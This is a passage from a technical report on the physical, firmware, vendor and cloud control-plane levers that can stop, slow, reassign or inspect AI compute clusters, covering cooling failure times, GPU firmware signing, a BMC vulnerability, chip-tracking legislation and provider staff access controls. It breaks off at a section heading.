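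The times for racks and pumps are estimates, because the best measurement concerns older equipment. ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, cites tests in which liquid-cooled servers began to throttle, or slow themselves down, about 30 seconds after the coolant flow stopped. Air-cooled servers have a calculated thermal time constant, a measure of how quickly temperature responds, of 5 to 10 minutes. But the servers in the liquid-cooling tests had a design power of at most 160 watts each, whereas a single current AI chip can draw about 1,000 watts. ASHRAE says today's more powerful servers need further study. The tests also measured when throttling began, which normally happens before an automatic shutdown.

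Estimates of how quickly newer hardware overheats without cooling vary widely. According to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second once the pumps lose power. Vertiv sells power and cooling equipment, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming estimate. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 25-kilogram, 5-kilowatt module would warm by 0.4 °C per second, using up a 25 °C margin in about a minute.

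How quickly a chip overheats after cooling stops depends mostly on how much material absorbs its heat. Copper needs about 385 joules to warm one kilogram by 1 °C, so a 1,000-watt chip would warm a half-kilogram copper plate by about 5 °C per second, ignoring the coolant and the rest of the server. At that rate, a 30 °C margin would last about six seconds. Coolant left in the plate would lengthen this time, while poor contact between the chip and the plate would shorten it.

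At any of these speeds, the tenant has little time to react. Lablup's cluster needed 18 seconds to save a checkpoint, so a save would finish in time only near the slower end of the range. The orbital paper also concludes that moving a workload takes too long to protect the chips, so the hardware has to cut its own power within seconds.

Designers can gain time during a cooling failure by adding pipe volume or a small tank of cold water, according to a column published by the engineering society ASME. The extra water helps only while the pumps are running, and Vertiv says that most liquid-cooled installations have no dedicated backup power for the cooling system. Bruno Berti of the data center operator NTT says in Data Center Dynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* that liquid cooling leaves "a lot less time" to deal with a stoppage. NTT had nearly 200 megawatts of liquid-cooled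 capacity and had seen no major failures.

An assessor should check whether the coolant pumps are on an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and who can change their settings. Losing coolant can be harder to reverse than losing power. Chips usually protect themselves from overheating, but according to Vertiv, memory, power regulators and storage may have weaker protection.

### Getting into the building

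A person at the rack can remove one server or take a drive that holds a tenant's data, which can't be done by controlling a breaker. A 1.3-terabyte checkpoint like those in Lablup's cluster fits on a single modern drive. But shared storage usually spreads each file over many drives, and an encrypted drive can't be read without the keys. GPU memory loses its contents when the power is cut, so a stolen GPU server contains the model only if the model is stored on its local drives.

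An attached device may be harder to notice than a missing drive. It could record network traffic or give an outsider a way in, and some attacks on protected memory also require physical access. Whoever controls the doors can let in others, including contractors, a manufacturer's technician or police with a warrant. The tenant may learn of a visit only if the operator reports it.

| Control | What it does | Main weakness | What a tenant can check |
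|---|---|---|---|
| Cage | Puts a locked mesh wall around one tenant's racks | The landlord may keep a key for emergencies | Who holds keys, and whether numbered seals are intact |
| Entry log | Records which badge opened which door, and when | The operator keeps the log, and one person can follow another in | Whether entries match work orders and server alarms |
| Cameras | Record who entered and what they did | Blind spots, and recordings that the operator deletes after a set time | Coverage and storage time, or footage from the tenant's own cameras |
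| Two-person rule | Requires two approved people for sensitive work | Both may work for the same company | Whether one of the two must be the tenant's employee |

The best evidence comes from comparing records that different companies keep. For example, if a tenant's server lost a drive on a night when the landlord's door log shows no visit, someone has to explain the discrepancy. The comparison is much weaker evidence when one provider keeps both the door log and the server records.

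How much a tenant can verify depends on what it rents. A company with its own cage can usually visit, install cameras and inspect its seals. A cloud customer typically has no right to enter and relies on audit reports such as SOC 2. An auditor who tests a sample of entries can show that the operator generally followed its procedures, but cannot rule out that someone opened a particular rack. For very sensitive workloads, the contract should therefore entitle the tenant to prompt notice of every visit to its racks and a copy of the original records.

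### How precisely these levers work

Cutting power or cooling can stop workloads, but it is a poor way to stop just one. A facility operator can cut off a hall or a row, which affects only one tenant if no other tenant occupies it.

Cutting power to individual racks is more precise. Some racks have outlets that an administrator can turn off remotely, and a provider can power down a single server through its management controller. In a shared cloud, whoever cuts the power needs the provider's records to know whose job is on which machine, and the scheduler may restart that job elsewhere. A dedicated cluster is easier to target because one tenant uses every rack. Turning off one 72-GPU rack, less than 0.1% of a 100,000-GPU cluster, can halt a synchronous run until it restarts without that rack.

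A partial power cap can slow a workload without stopping it. The power a chip uses for computing is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. If voltage falls in step with speed, power varies with the cube of speed, so halving the power leaves about 79% of the speed. Real chips usually lose more speed than this, because they also leak current and need a minimum voltage. A moderate cap may still reduce a tenant's work by a smaller percentage than it reduces electricity use.

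But the facility operator usually cannot set such a cap on individual chips, because that takes administrator access to the servers. The operator has to ask the cluster provider or tenant to reduce its load, and whoever administers the servers chooses which jobs to slow down. If the provider or tenant refuses, the operator can open a breaker.

None of these switches can make a chip run someone else's job. On a site short of power, a landlord could cut off one tenant and sell the electricity to another that has idle machines, but the first tenant's chips would sit unused.

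Entry to the building is a partial exception, because a thief who carries out a server can put it to other uses, and one who takes an unencrypted drive may be able to copy a model. To use anything as large as a rack of liquid-cooled GPUs, the thief would also need another building able to power and cool it.

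## Checking what firmware and chip vendors can still do after the sale

The companies that make a cluster's chips and servers keep some control after the sale because only they can write certain code, and because the operator still needs their updates, licenses and parts. They usually have no staff in the building and no access to its breakers. An assessor should find out both what code each vendor can produce and whether the vendor can get that code onto an installed machine.

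### Who can change the firmware on a GPU

NVIDIA designs most of the GPUs used for AI, and its current data center models run only firmware that carries its digital signature. NVIDIA signs each file with a private key, so the GPU can check that the signature is NVIDIA's and that nobody has changed the file since. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes this process, called secure boot. It starts from a part of the chip that nobody can alter after manufacture, and each layer of software checks the next before running it. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks any change to it until the GPU resets.

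Some of this firmware comes with the driver, the software through which the operating system uses the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on NVIDIA's H100 chip, the driver passes signed firmware to a security processor on the GPU, which checks the signatures before starting the code that sets up the GPU and manages its resources. Installing a new driver may therefore change the GPU's firmware too. On rented bare metal, the person installing it may be the tenant, while the provider usually controls the firmware stored on the card.

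A firmware update can change clock speeds, power limits, error handling and security settings. In principle, NVIDIA could write a version that blocks certain jobs or stops working on a set date. A valid signature shows who released the code, but not that the code is harmless. Gu and colleagues note that signed firmware can still have security flaws.

An operator can decline to install an update, and the old version normally keeps running. But the operator can't replace the firmware with its own. NVIDIA publishes the source code of one part of the driver, which an operator can read and modify, but changing even one byte of the firmware invalidates its signature. Secure boot should then reject the file, even if the person loading it has full control of the server.

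Refusing updates leaves known flaws unfixed. New AI software may also need a newer driver, and a customer who relies on vendor-certified attestation reports may not accept old firmware. Updates can also be hard to reverse, because some chips reject older versions after running a newer one.

Other companies hold signing keys for the rest of the server's software. The motherboard checks the operating system against stored certificates, often from Microsoft, Red Hat or Canonical, and halts startup if the check fails. Server owners can usually add their own certificates, so these companies have less control over the operating system than NVIDIA has over GPU firmware.

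### Writing code and reaching the machine

Even with the signing key, NVIDIA can get its code onto GPUs it has sold only if the operator opens a channel or NVIDIA built one into the product before the sale.

| Channel | What the vendor could do | What the operator must do first | How the operator can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware or driver | Change how the GPU behaves | Install it and reset the GPU | Keep the old version |
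| Monitoring software | Read measurements from the machines | Install it and let it send data out | Remove it or block its traffic |
| Remote support account | Anything the account permits | Create the account | Disable the account |
| License server | Withhold features that need a license | Install software that checks for one | Switch to software without the check |
| Function hidden in the original product | Unknown | Nothing | Replace the product |

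The last row is the hardest to investigate. Refusing updates protects an operator from future code, but not from a function that was present at delivery. Disconnecting the machines from the internet would block a hidden function that waits for an outside signal, but not one that runs on a timer. Gu and colleagues could directly examine only the published part of the driver, and inferred much of how the rest works from patents, presentations and experiments. There is no public evidence of a hidden shutdown function in NVIDIA's chips, but outsiders can't rule one out by inspection.

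### The management controller

A server's management controller, or BMC, has its own processor, firmware and network connection, and stays on when the server is off. Staff use it to switch the server on or off, reinstall its operating system and update its firmware without visiting the rack. Gu and colleagues also list it as a way to change GPU settings from outside the operating system.

Anyone with administrator rights on the controller can stop a server within seconds. They could also start the server with different software, which would let them reassign the hardware and might let them copy data from unencrypted drives. Operators therefore usually put these controllers on a separate management network that neither tenants nor the internet can reach. The provider normally keeps this access on bare-metal servers.

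The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes most of the controller chips. Many server makers buy the firmware, MegaRAC, from the American company AMI. Others write their own or use the open-source OpenBMC. A flaw in one supplier's firmware can therefore affect servers from many brands.

In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed such a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, which has the maximum severity score of 10. It let anyone who could reach the controller over a network bypass its login. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, ASUS and ASRock Rack, including an HPE model that holds eight AI GPUs. An attacker could take full control of a server, install malware beneath its operating system, force it to restart endlessly or leave it unable to start.

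AMI released a fix the same month, but each server maker had to adapt it and each operator had to install it. On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies three weeks to deal with it. The listing is evidence of real attacks, but not necessarily on AI clusters, because the agency didn't identify the attackers or their targets.

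The flaw gave control to outsiders, not to AMI. A controller supplier can take control of a server after the sale only if it can reach the management network or persuade the operator to install an update. An assessor should ask for the firmware version on each server model and a list of everyone who can connect to the management network, including suppliers.

### The dispute over kill switches

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within US export limits. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

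NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any backdoor. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch built into hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He said software for finding or wiping a lost phone is different because the owner chooses to use it.

The security of every current NVIDIA data center GPU already depends on keeping the firmware signing key secret, so NVIDIA's argument doesn't rule out all centralized control. But someone who stole that key would still have to get malicious firmware onto each machine, while someone who took control of a remote kill switch could stop many machines at once without access to any of them. Reber's objection is therefore strongest against remote shutdown.

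Supporters of hardware controls want a way to deal with smuggled chips, whose owners NVIDIA and governments can't hold to account. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie proposed "offline licensing," in which firmware stops a chip from working unless it has an up-to-date license from a regulator. He argued that public documents suggest the H100 already has the security features needed for a basic version, which could arrive as a firmware update. People with physical access might defeat it, but doing so reliably on thousands of chips could be difficult and expensive.

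A GPU that required a license of this kind would stop unless its license was renewed, whereas today's GPUs keep running until someone stops them. If licenses lasted 30 days and the regulator stopped renewing them at a random moment, the chips would run for 15 more days on average. The regulator could stop one cluster without any connection to it and restore it later. Licensing would let the regulator block work on the chips, but not run its own. A failure in the licensing system could also stop operators who had done nothing wrong.

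### What a location check can establish

A location check is a weaker measure, since it only helps someone find out where a chip is. One method times a signal's round trip between the chip and computers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. If the round trip takes ρ seconds, the chip is at most ½ρκc away, where c is the speed of light and κ, about two-thirds, allows for the slower speed in optical fiber. A reply in 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within about 79 kilometers.

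Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the method on rented GPUs. Using replies from 168 measurement points, they placed one NVIDIA B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed site and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. An older V100 had fewer measurement points nearby, and they could place it only within 270 kilometers. In another test, they used signals sent from the rented machine and could narrow its position only to a continent, which wasn't precise enough to distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik.

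An operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster, so a slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away. An operator could also pass the request to a second GPU in a permitted country. To counter this, Alpay and Alpay recorded tiny differences in how quickly each part of a chip reaches its memory, and used them as a fingerprint. Their test told two GPUs apart perfectly, but the GPUs were different models. The paper relies on earlier research for the harder task of distinguishing two chips of the same model.

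A tenant can check a chip's location without special access or the vendor's help. But the check works only if the operator cooperates, since whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the test or cut the power. The location also doesn't show who is using the chip remotely.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's own software

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, lists three options in the draft: inspections of data centers, statements from companies about where their chips are, and signals from the chips. The last option is the toughest, because a GPU would have to signal its location when it comes online.

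The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond when the magazine asked about Foster's account. The tests by Alpay and Alpay suggest that rough location checks are feasible, but not that checks can be made secure against a determined smuggler.

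By December 4, 2026, the bill was close to passage but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave his approval on December 3. According to Faisal, the bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The reported terms do not include remote shutdown.

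NVIDIA has monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced as an optional service in December 2025. Operators install a program that sends measurements from their servers to a website NVIDIA hosts. NVIDIA says the program is "read-only," and outsiders can inspect its source code. TechSpot reports that it can show where GPUs are but can't disable them or change how they work.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require GPU clouds outside the United States to use its location-verification software, so that the clouds can verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US export-control agency. NVIDIA said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that the announcement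 gives no start date, list of chips or penalty for refusing. It also reports that well-resourced adversaries might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

According to Converge Digest, the software works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can obtain signed proof of a chip's identity only from Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It cannot obtain that proof from the H100 or H200, which are Hopper chips.

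For tenants, the main concern may be privacy. Fleet Intelligence collects data on processors, power, temperature and network links. Heim and colleagues described research that used similar readings to identify types of AI workload, so NVIDIA could learn something about a tenant's work without seeing its code or model. A tenant should ask whether the provider runs Fleet Intelligence and who can see the data it collects.

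### How long a cluster could run without its vendors

A vendor can also pressure an operator by withholding something the operator needs. The times below are estimates for a cluster that already works.

| What the vendor withholds | When the cluster first suffers | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| License that the software checks | Within hours, or when the license expires | Switch to software without the check |
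| Firmware and driver updates | Months to years, sooner after a serious flaw | Isolate the machines and keep old software |
| Help from support engineers | At the next fault its own staff can't diagnose | Hire experienced staff |
| Spare parts and repairs | When its spares run out | Take parts from dead servers or use independent repair shops |
| New chips | At the next expansion | Rent capacity or buy from another maker |

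License checks take effect faster than a vendor's other controls, but only some software has them. NVIDIA's ordinary data center driver runs without a license check, while its software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines slows down if the check fails. In the Lablup cluster, servers stayed out of the pool after a hardware replacement because licenses were missing.

Withholding spare parts would take longer to affect a cluster. Lablup's 504 GPUs had a failure every 56 hours, or about 0.3 failures per GPU per year. Salpekar and colleagues' estimate for 100,000 GPUs works out to almost the same rate. A restart clears many failures, and neither figure shows how many require a new GPU. If between a tenth and a third of failures do, Lablup's cluster would lose about 15 to 50 GPUs a year, or 3% to 10%.

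The largest job there needed 60 of the 63 servers, which left three spares. If each failed GPU puts its whole eight-GPU server out of use, the spares last between three and ten weeks. If technicians can move working GPUs between servers, the same three servers provide 24 spare GPUs, enough for about 6 to 19 months. In general, S spare GPUs last about S/(N × f) years in a cluster of N GPUs, where f is the share that needs replacing each year.

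If spares ran out, the tenant could still use the cluster by adjusting its job to run on fewer servers, more slowly. At these failure rates, 73% to 91% of the GPUs would still work after three years without replacements, if technicians could keep regrouping them into complete servers. Older chips may fail more often, and dense racks of 72 GPUs with specialized cooling and connections would probably be harder to maintain. Failed network switches could also stop large jobs even while most of the GPUs still worked.

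Independent repair can extend these times. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing NVIDIA chips that the US bars from sale to China, with one firm handling up to 500 a month. A cluster cut off from its vendors could therefore do useful work for probably several years, although its largest synchronous jobs might have to shrink within weeks or months.

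Control over future supply may give NVIDIA more influence than withholding support. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that GPU clouds must name their customers and state each one's needs before NVIDIA allocates chips. NVIDIA can also reportedly take chips back if the data center meant to house them falls behind schedule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that NVIDIA has told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region must reportedly join a monitoring program to become official partners.

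NVIDIA hasn't published the customer-list rules, and all these accounts rest on reports about private dealings. If they are accurate, the company can influence which tenants a GPU cloud accepts without touching an installed machine. A cloud that already has all the chips it wants could refuse NVIDIA's demands and keep running. A cloud waiting for a large order has much more to lose, so an assessor should compare an operator's unfilled orders with the number of GPUs it already runs.

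## Checking what the cloud provider's control plane can do to a customer's workload

Unlike a chip maker, a cloud provider usually doesn't need anyone else to give it access to the machines. Most of the control-plane commands that could harm a tenant are ones the provider uses every day for maintenance, billing and repairs.

The provider's staff, its automated systems and the customer's own administrators can all issue commands through the control plane. Anyone who steals a customer administrator's credentials gets that administrator's powers over the account. Some customers buy through a reseller, which may also be able to suspend their service.

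### What each operation does

| Operation | Powers it gives | Notice in provider documents |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Stop | AWS: may take effect as soon as it notifies the customer. Google: usually a warning by email, but none in a security emergency |
| Stop or delete a machine | Stop; deletion can also destroy data | For planned maintenance, 10 or 60 minutes for Google's GPU machines and 10 to 15 minutes at Microsoft |
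| Reclaim interruptible capacity | Stop, reassign | Two minutes at AWS, up to 30 seconds at Microsoft, up to 30 seconds at Google by default |
| Move a job | Reassign; the provider's systems also copy the job's memory | A warning at Google, 15 minutes at Microsoft |
| Snapshot a disk | Copy; inspect, if the disk is readable | No standard notice |
| Reset credentials | All four, once someone logs in | No standard notice |
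| Change network rules | Stop; inspect, if the rule duplicates traffic | No standard notice |

Cloud providers can suspend a customer's account or project. AWS's customer agreement lets it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for a material breach, according to an excerpt dated August 14, 2026 on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. When Google Cloud suspends a project, it shuts down the project's workloads, locks out its users and emails its owners. In a help page saved in 2024, Google said it might give no advance warning if a violation created an emergency security issue.

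A reseller's suspension can be milder. Google Cloud tells its resellers that suspending a customer's billing account leaves existing machines running but prevents the customer from creating new ones. A training run could then continue until a machine failed and the customer had no spare.

A snapshot copies a disk while the machine keeps running, so the workload shows no sign of it. If a tenant's administrator takes the snapshot, the tenant's audit log normally records the command. Encryption protects the copy only from people who can't use the key, and by default the large cloud providers manage that key.

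Google and Microsoft both let an authorized user reset credentials on a running Linux machine, adding a login key or changing a password through a small program inside it called an agent. Anyone who can send that command may be able to log in as an administrator, then read or copy the model's weights or start a different job. A tenant can remove the agent, but may then be unable to regain access if it gets locked out.

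Changes to network rules take effect within seconds. Blocking outside traffic cuts a service off from its users while its GPUs keep running, and blocking traffic between servers would halt a synchronous training run. AWS and Google also offer tools that copy a machine's traffic to another machine for monitoring, which exposes anything the tenant hasn't encrypted.

### How much warning a GPU job gets

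Google gives less notice of maintenance on its newest GPU machines than on its older ones. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* lists 60 minutes' notice for most GPU machines, but 10 minutes for the A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra, which have NVIDIA's Blackwell and H200 chips. Another Google Cloud page still lists one hour for GPU machines in general, and says some series get a longer warning through a separate channel. A tenant should therefore test which warning its own machines receive.

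That page also says that maintenance typically happens every two weeks and erases the machine's local disks. Whoever schedules the maintenance can slow a run considerably without singling it out, because a synchronous job halts when any of its servers stops. If 63 servers, the number in the Lablup cluster, each stopped once every two weeks at a different time, a synchronous job using all of them would halt 4.5 times a day on average, compared with once every two weeks if they all stopped together.

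Microsoft's *Azure Metadata Service* lists a minimum notice of 15 minutes before a planned pause or reboot and 10 minutes before Microsoft redeploys a machine to other hardware. When Microsoft predicts a hardware failure, it tries to give seven days' notice. The tenant can approve an event early but can't refuse it, because Microsoft treats silence as approval once the notice period ends. If hardware has already failed, Microsoft starts recovery immediately, without notice. The minimum is therefore a rule that Microsoft's software follows in ordinary maintenance but can act without.

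Interruptible machines, often called spot instances, get much less. Providers sell them at a discount, up to 91% at Google, in exchange for the right to take them back.

- Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* describes a shutdown period of up to 30 seconds, which Google doesn't guarantee. A tenant can ask for a further 120 seconds' notice, a feature still in preview.
- AWS sends a warning two minutes ahead, also without a guarantee. If the customer has chosen hibernation, which saves the machine's memory, the interruption begins immediately.
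- Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* says Azure will attempt to deliver a warning up to 30 seconds before eviction.

A save took 18 seconds on the Lablup cluster. That fits easily into two minutes, but Google's default period of 30 seconds leaves at most 12 seconds to detect the signal and get every server to respond.

Reclaiming capacity also lets the provider reassign hardware. AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions* says that AWS takes machines back mainly to repurpose them. Google doesn't tell customers why it reclaimed a particular machine, so a tenant couldn't tell whether the cause was ordinary demand or a decision to favor another customer. Google doesn't sell its bare-metal or A4X machines as reclaimable capacity.

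### Why providers restart GPU machines instead of moving them

Google can move most ordinary virtual machines to another host while they run, a process called live migration. Its software copies the machine's memory to the new host and tracks the parts that change during the copy. It then pauses the machine, typically for much less than a second, and sends what remains. The new copy takes over, and the software deletes the old one and records the move in the customer's log.

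Copying a running workload's memory in rounds works only if the software can copy memory faster than the workload changes it. If the link carries B gigabytes per second and the workload changes D gigabytes per second, each round leaves D/B times as much to send as the round before, so the remainder shrinks only when D is smaller than B. Copying 180 gigabytes from one GPU over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second takes 3.6 seconds. A training job may rewrite most of that memory in every step, and a step can take only a few seconds, so D may be close to B.

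The software could pause the machine for those 3.6 seconds, which would still be quicker than a restart. But a rented virtual machine usually communicates directly with its GPU, so the hypervisor doesn't detect changes in GPU memory and can't save the GPU's internal state without the chip maker's help. The provider would also have to move or rebuild the GPU's direct network connections to many other servers. Google excludes one of its supercomputing machines from live migration because it has the same kind of network connection, and says that moving it would severely hurt performance and that restarting from a checkpoint is better.

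Google therefore sets its GPU machines to stop for maintenance. It also doesn't live-migrate bare-metal machines or machines that use its own AI chips, called TPUs. One advantage for tenants is that the provider can't use live migration to move their jobs between hosts without their noticing, since a restart is hard to miss.

### Microsoft's demonstration that a job can move without its user's help

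Microsoft got around some of these obstacles by working one level higher, in the software between the job and its GPUs. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler Microsoft designed for hundreds of thousands of AI chips around the world. It can pause a training job, move it to another data center or region, and resume it from the instruction where it stopped, without changes to the user's code.

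Singularity intercepts each command that a job sends to its GPUs and passes it to a separate program that controls the GPU. To move a job, the scheduler waits until no messages are in transit between the job's parts. It then saves the contents of main and GPU memory, uploads them to Microsoft's storage, downloads them to the new machines and resumes the job from the same point. In tests with 16 GPUs, moving a job took 28 to 64 seconds. Moving an 8-billion-parameter language model on 32 GPUs took 141 seconds, including 98 for the upload and download. For most models, the interception slowed normal work by less than 3%.

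The scheduler can also reduce the number of GPUs a job uses without the job's code detecting it. The 8-billion-parameter model kept its 32 worker processes while Singularity moved them onto 16 GPUs, where pairs of workers took turns on each chip. The user would see only slower progress. Microsoft's proposed price tiers allowed for this slowdown. A "standard" job had a target of 70% of the speed it would get on dedicated machines, so a 10-day job could take 14.3 days without the provider missing its target.

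A system like this lets the provider reassign hardware. It might also let the provider copy the model, because each saved job, including the weights, passes through the provider's storage. But it depends on loading the provider's software into the tenant's job, which a tenant can avoid by installing its own software on bare metal. Shukla and colleagues also tested the system on at most 32 GPUs, of a type now several generations old, so their timings are weak evidence of how long it would take on a run using 100,000.

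Parts of the method have since become ordinary products. NVIDIA's *Live Migration* covers virtual machines that use its GPU-sharing software on systems from Red Hat, Ubuntu and VMware. A company that runs a private cloud on such software may therefore be able to move running virtual machines that use GPUs, which Google's public cloud does not do. In 2024 NVIDIA also released a tool that saves the GPU state of a running program, and AWS added a feature to its HyperPod training service that pauses lower-priority jobs and resumes them from a checkpoint. The customer's administrators set the priorities in HyperPod, so they primarily hold the power to reassign.

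Large training jobs on rented machines still mostly rely on checkpoints that their own software saves. An assessor should ask whether the provider's scheduler can pause or resize a job without involving the tenant's software, and where it stores the saved state.

### What the provider can read

| What the tenant rents | Content the provider could technically reach |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Memory, through a conventional hypervisor; disks, if it controls the keys |
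| Bare metal | Unencrypted network traffic and storage; local disks, if it restarts the server with other software and they are not encrypted |
| Managed AI service | Prompts, answers, training data and any weights the customer uploads or adjusts |

A managed AI service gives the provider the broadest access, because the provider's own software has to process the customer's data. The provider may promise not to keep prompts or show them to staff, but the customer can't enforce that promise through its own settings. In principle, hardware encryption can protect memory even from the hypervisor.

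Bare metal removes the hypervisor, but the server may still contain other equipment the provider controls. AWS servers contain Nitro cards, separate devices that manage the server and handle its storage and network traffic. A tenant that rents a whole AWS server still sends its data through hardware that AWS designed and updates.

The provider's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on what the customer could have trained. The provider can work this out without reading any of the customer's content. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, proposed using this information to enforce export controls and supported the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a since-revoked US executive order. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at most, so a customer would need roughly 39,000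 of them for 30 days to reach that threshold at full speed, or about 96,000 at 40% of full speed. If a customer rented only 10,000 for a month, the provider can therefore rule out a run of that size from the bill alone.

The provider can't tell from billing what the customer did with the computing time. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to use their chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. The load on a service answering users should instead rise and fall with their daily activity. Some studies of other large computing jobs identified the type of job from power draw alone, which would let a landlord with only an electricity meter for each rack use the method.

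Tenants can disguise these patterns, for example by adding pointless work, but this slows their workloads. They can hardly hide how many machines they rented. Heim and colleagues also cautioned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant a report to a regulator. A provider's own records can still support action against a customer. When Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025, it said it had relied on its business records and had not read the customer's content.

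### How providers restrict their own staff

AWS has gone furthest in describing a technical limit on its employees. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access. According to AWS, nobody can log in to the hosts in its Nitro System or read the memory of customers' machines, and staff can only use a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS accepts that this makes subtle faults harder to diagnose, since its engineers can't examine the server in place and may have to reproduce the problem on separate test hardware with the customer's help.

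AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design of its Nitro System. The German version of the review, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), found no design gaps that would undermine seven claims AWS makes about the system. AWS claims, for example, that staff can't log in to hosts, that the system logs every use of an administrative command, and that hosts run only tested and signed software.

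The review is useful, but its evidence came mostly from interviews with AWS engineers and documents AWS supplied, and the reviewers did no hands-on testing. They did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards or physical security. They also left out the general control plane for AWS's virtual machines, where a command to stop a customer's machine would normally start. They therefore concluded that the design AWS described would support the claims if AWS built it that way.

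The restrictions also apply mainly to inspecting and copying. Redford and Kuan write that AWS chose a design in which malicious misuse would do about as much damage as a minor hardware failure. Quotas limit how many systems one person's authorized access can affect, and access tokens expire quickly. A rogue employee might still stop some customers' machines, but should not be able to inspect them or stop a whole region at once.

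Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a newer component that separates virtual machines from one another and from the rest of the hypervisor. AWS has mathematical proofs that this component keeps each virtual machine's data private as AWS creates, runs and removes the machine. The proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the source code into a working program, behave correctly. The proofs are stronger evidence than interviews about a design, and AWS plans to let third parties inspect them and the code. But so far AWS offers the component on machines with its own Graviton5 processors, so it may not protect a tenant on a GPU server.

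Google and Microsoft let customers control some access by individual employees. With Google's Access Approval, staff need the customer's permission to reach their content in a covered service, but automated systems can process the content without permission. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox works similarly, and a request expires if the customer doesn't answer within four days. Microsoft lists exceptions for emergencies such as a major outage, for engineers who come across customer data by accident during other repairs, and for legal demands. Customers have to turn on both systems themselves.

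### When the supervisor can't judge the work

ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers lacked the required clearances, so for nearly a decade "digital escorts" in the United States who had clearances entered commands for them. Some escorts had little programming experience and earned little more than minimum wage, and one told ProPublica that they could not tell whether the engineers' work was malicious.

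Microsoft said that the engineers had no direct access to customer data and that it followed the government's rules. Within days of ProPublica's report, it said it would stop using engineers in China for this work. The report showed that a system can require a person to approve commands even when that person is unable to judge them, but it did not show that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data.

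Customer approval can have the same weakness. A customer who approves a support request usually knows the engineer's stated purpose but may not understand each command. A short list of permitted commands, like the one AWS describes, is easier to supervise because nobody has to judge an unfamiliar script during a repair.

| Restriction | Who could change it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro's ban on staff logins | AWS, by approving and signing new software | Stopping machines through permitted commands |
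| Google's Access Approval | The customer can switch it off; Google decides which services it covers | Access by automated systems |
| Microsoft's Customer Lockbox | The customer can switch it off; Microsoft sets the exceptions | Emergencies, accidental exposure and legal demands |
| Microsoft's escorts | Microsoft, within Defense Department rules | Commands the escort doesn't understand |

All four restrict employees more than they restrict the company. AWS's hosts accept only software that AWS has signed, which should stop a lone employee from adding a way in but doesn't stop AWS's management from ordering a new version that contains one. Several engineers would have to cooperate, and the order would leave internal records, but the tenant might never see those records. An assessor should ask whether the tenant can check which version is running and whether the provider has to announce changes.

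### Two failures that show how far a control plane reaches

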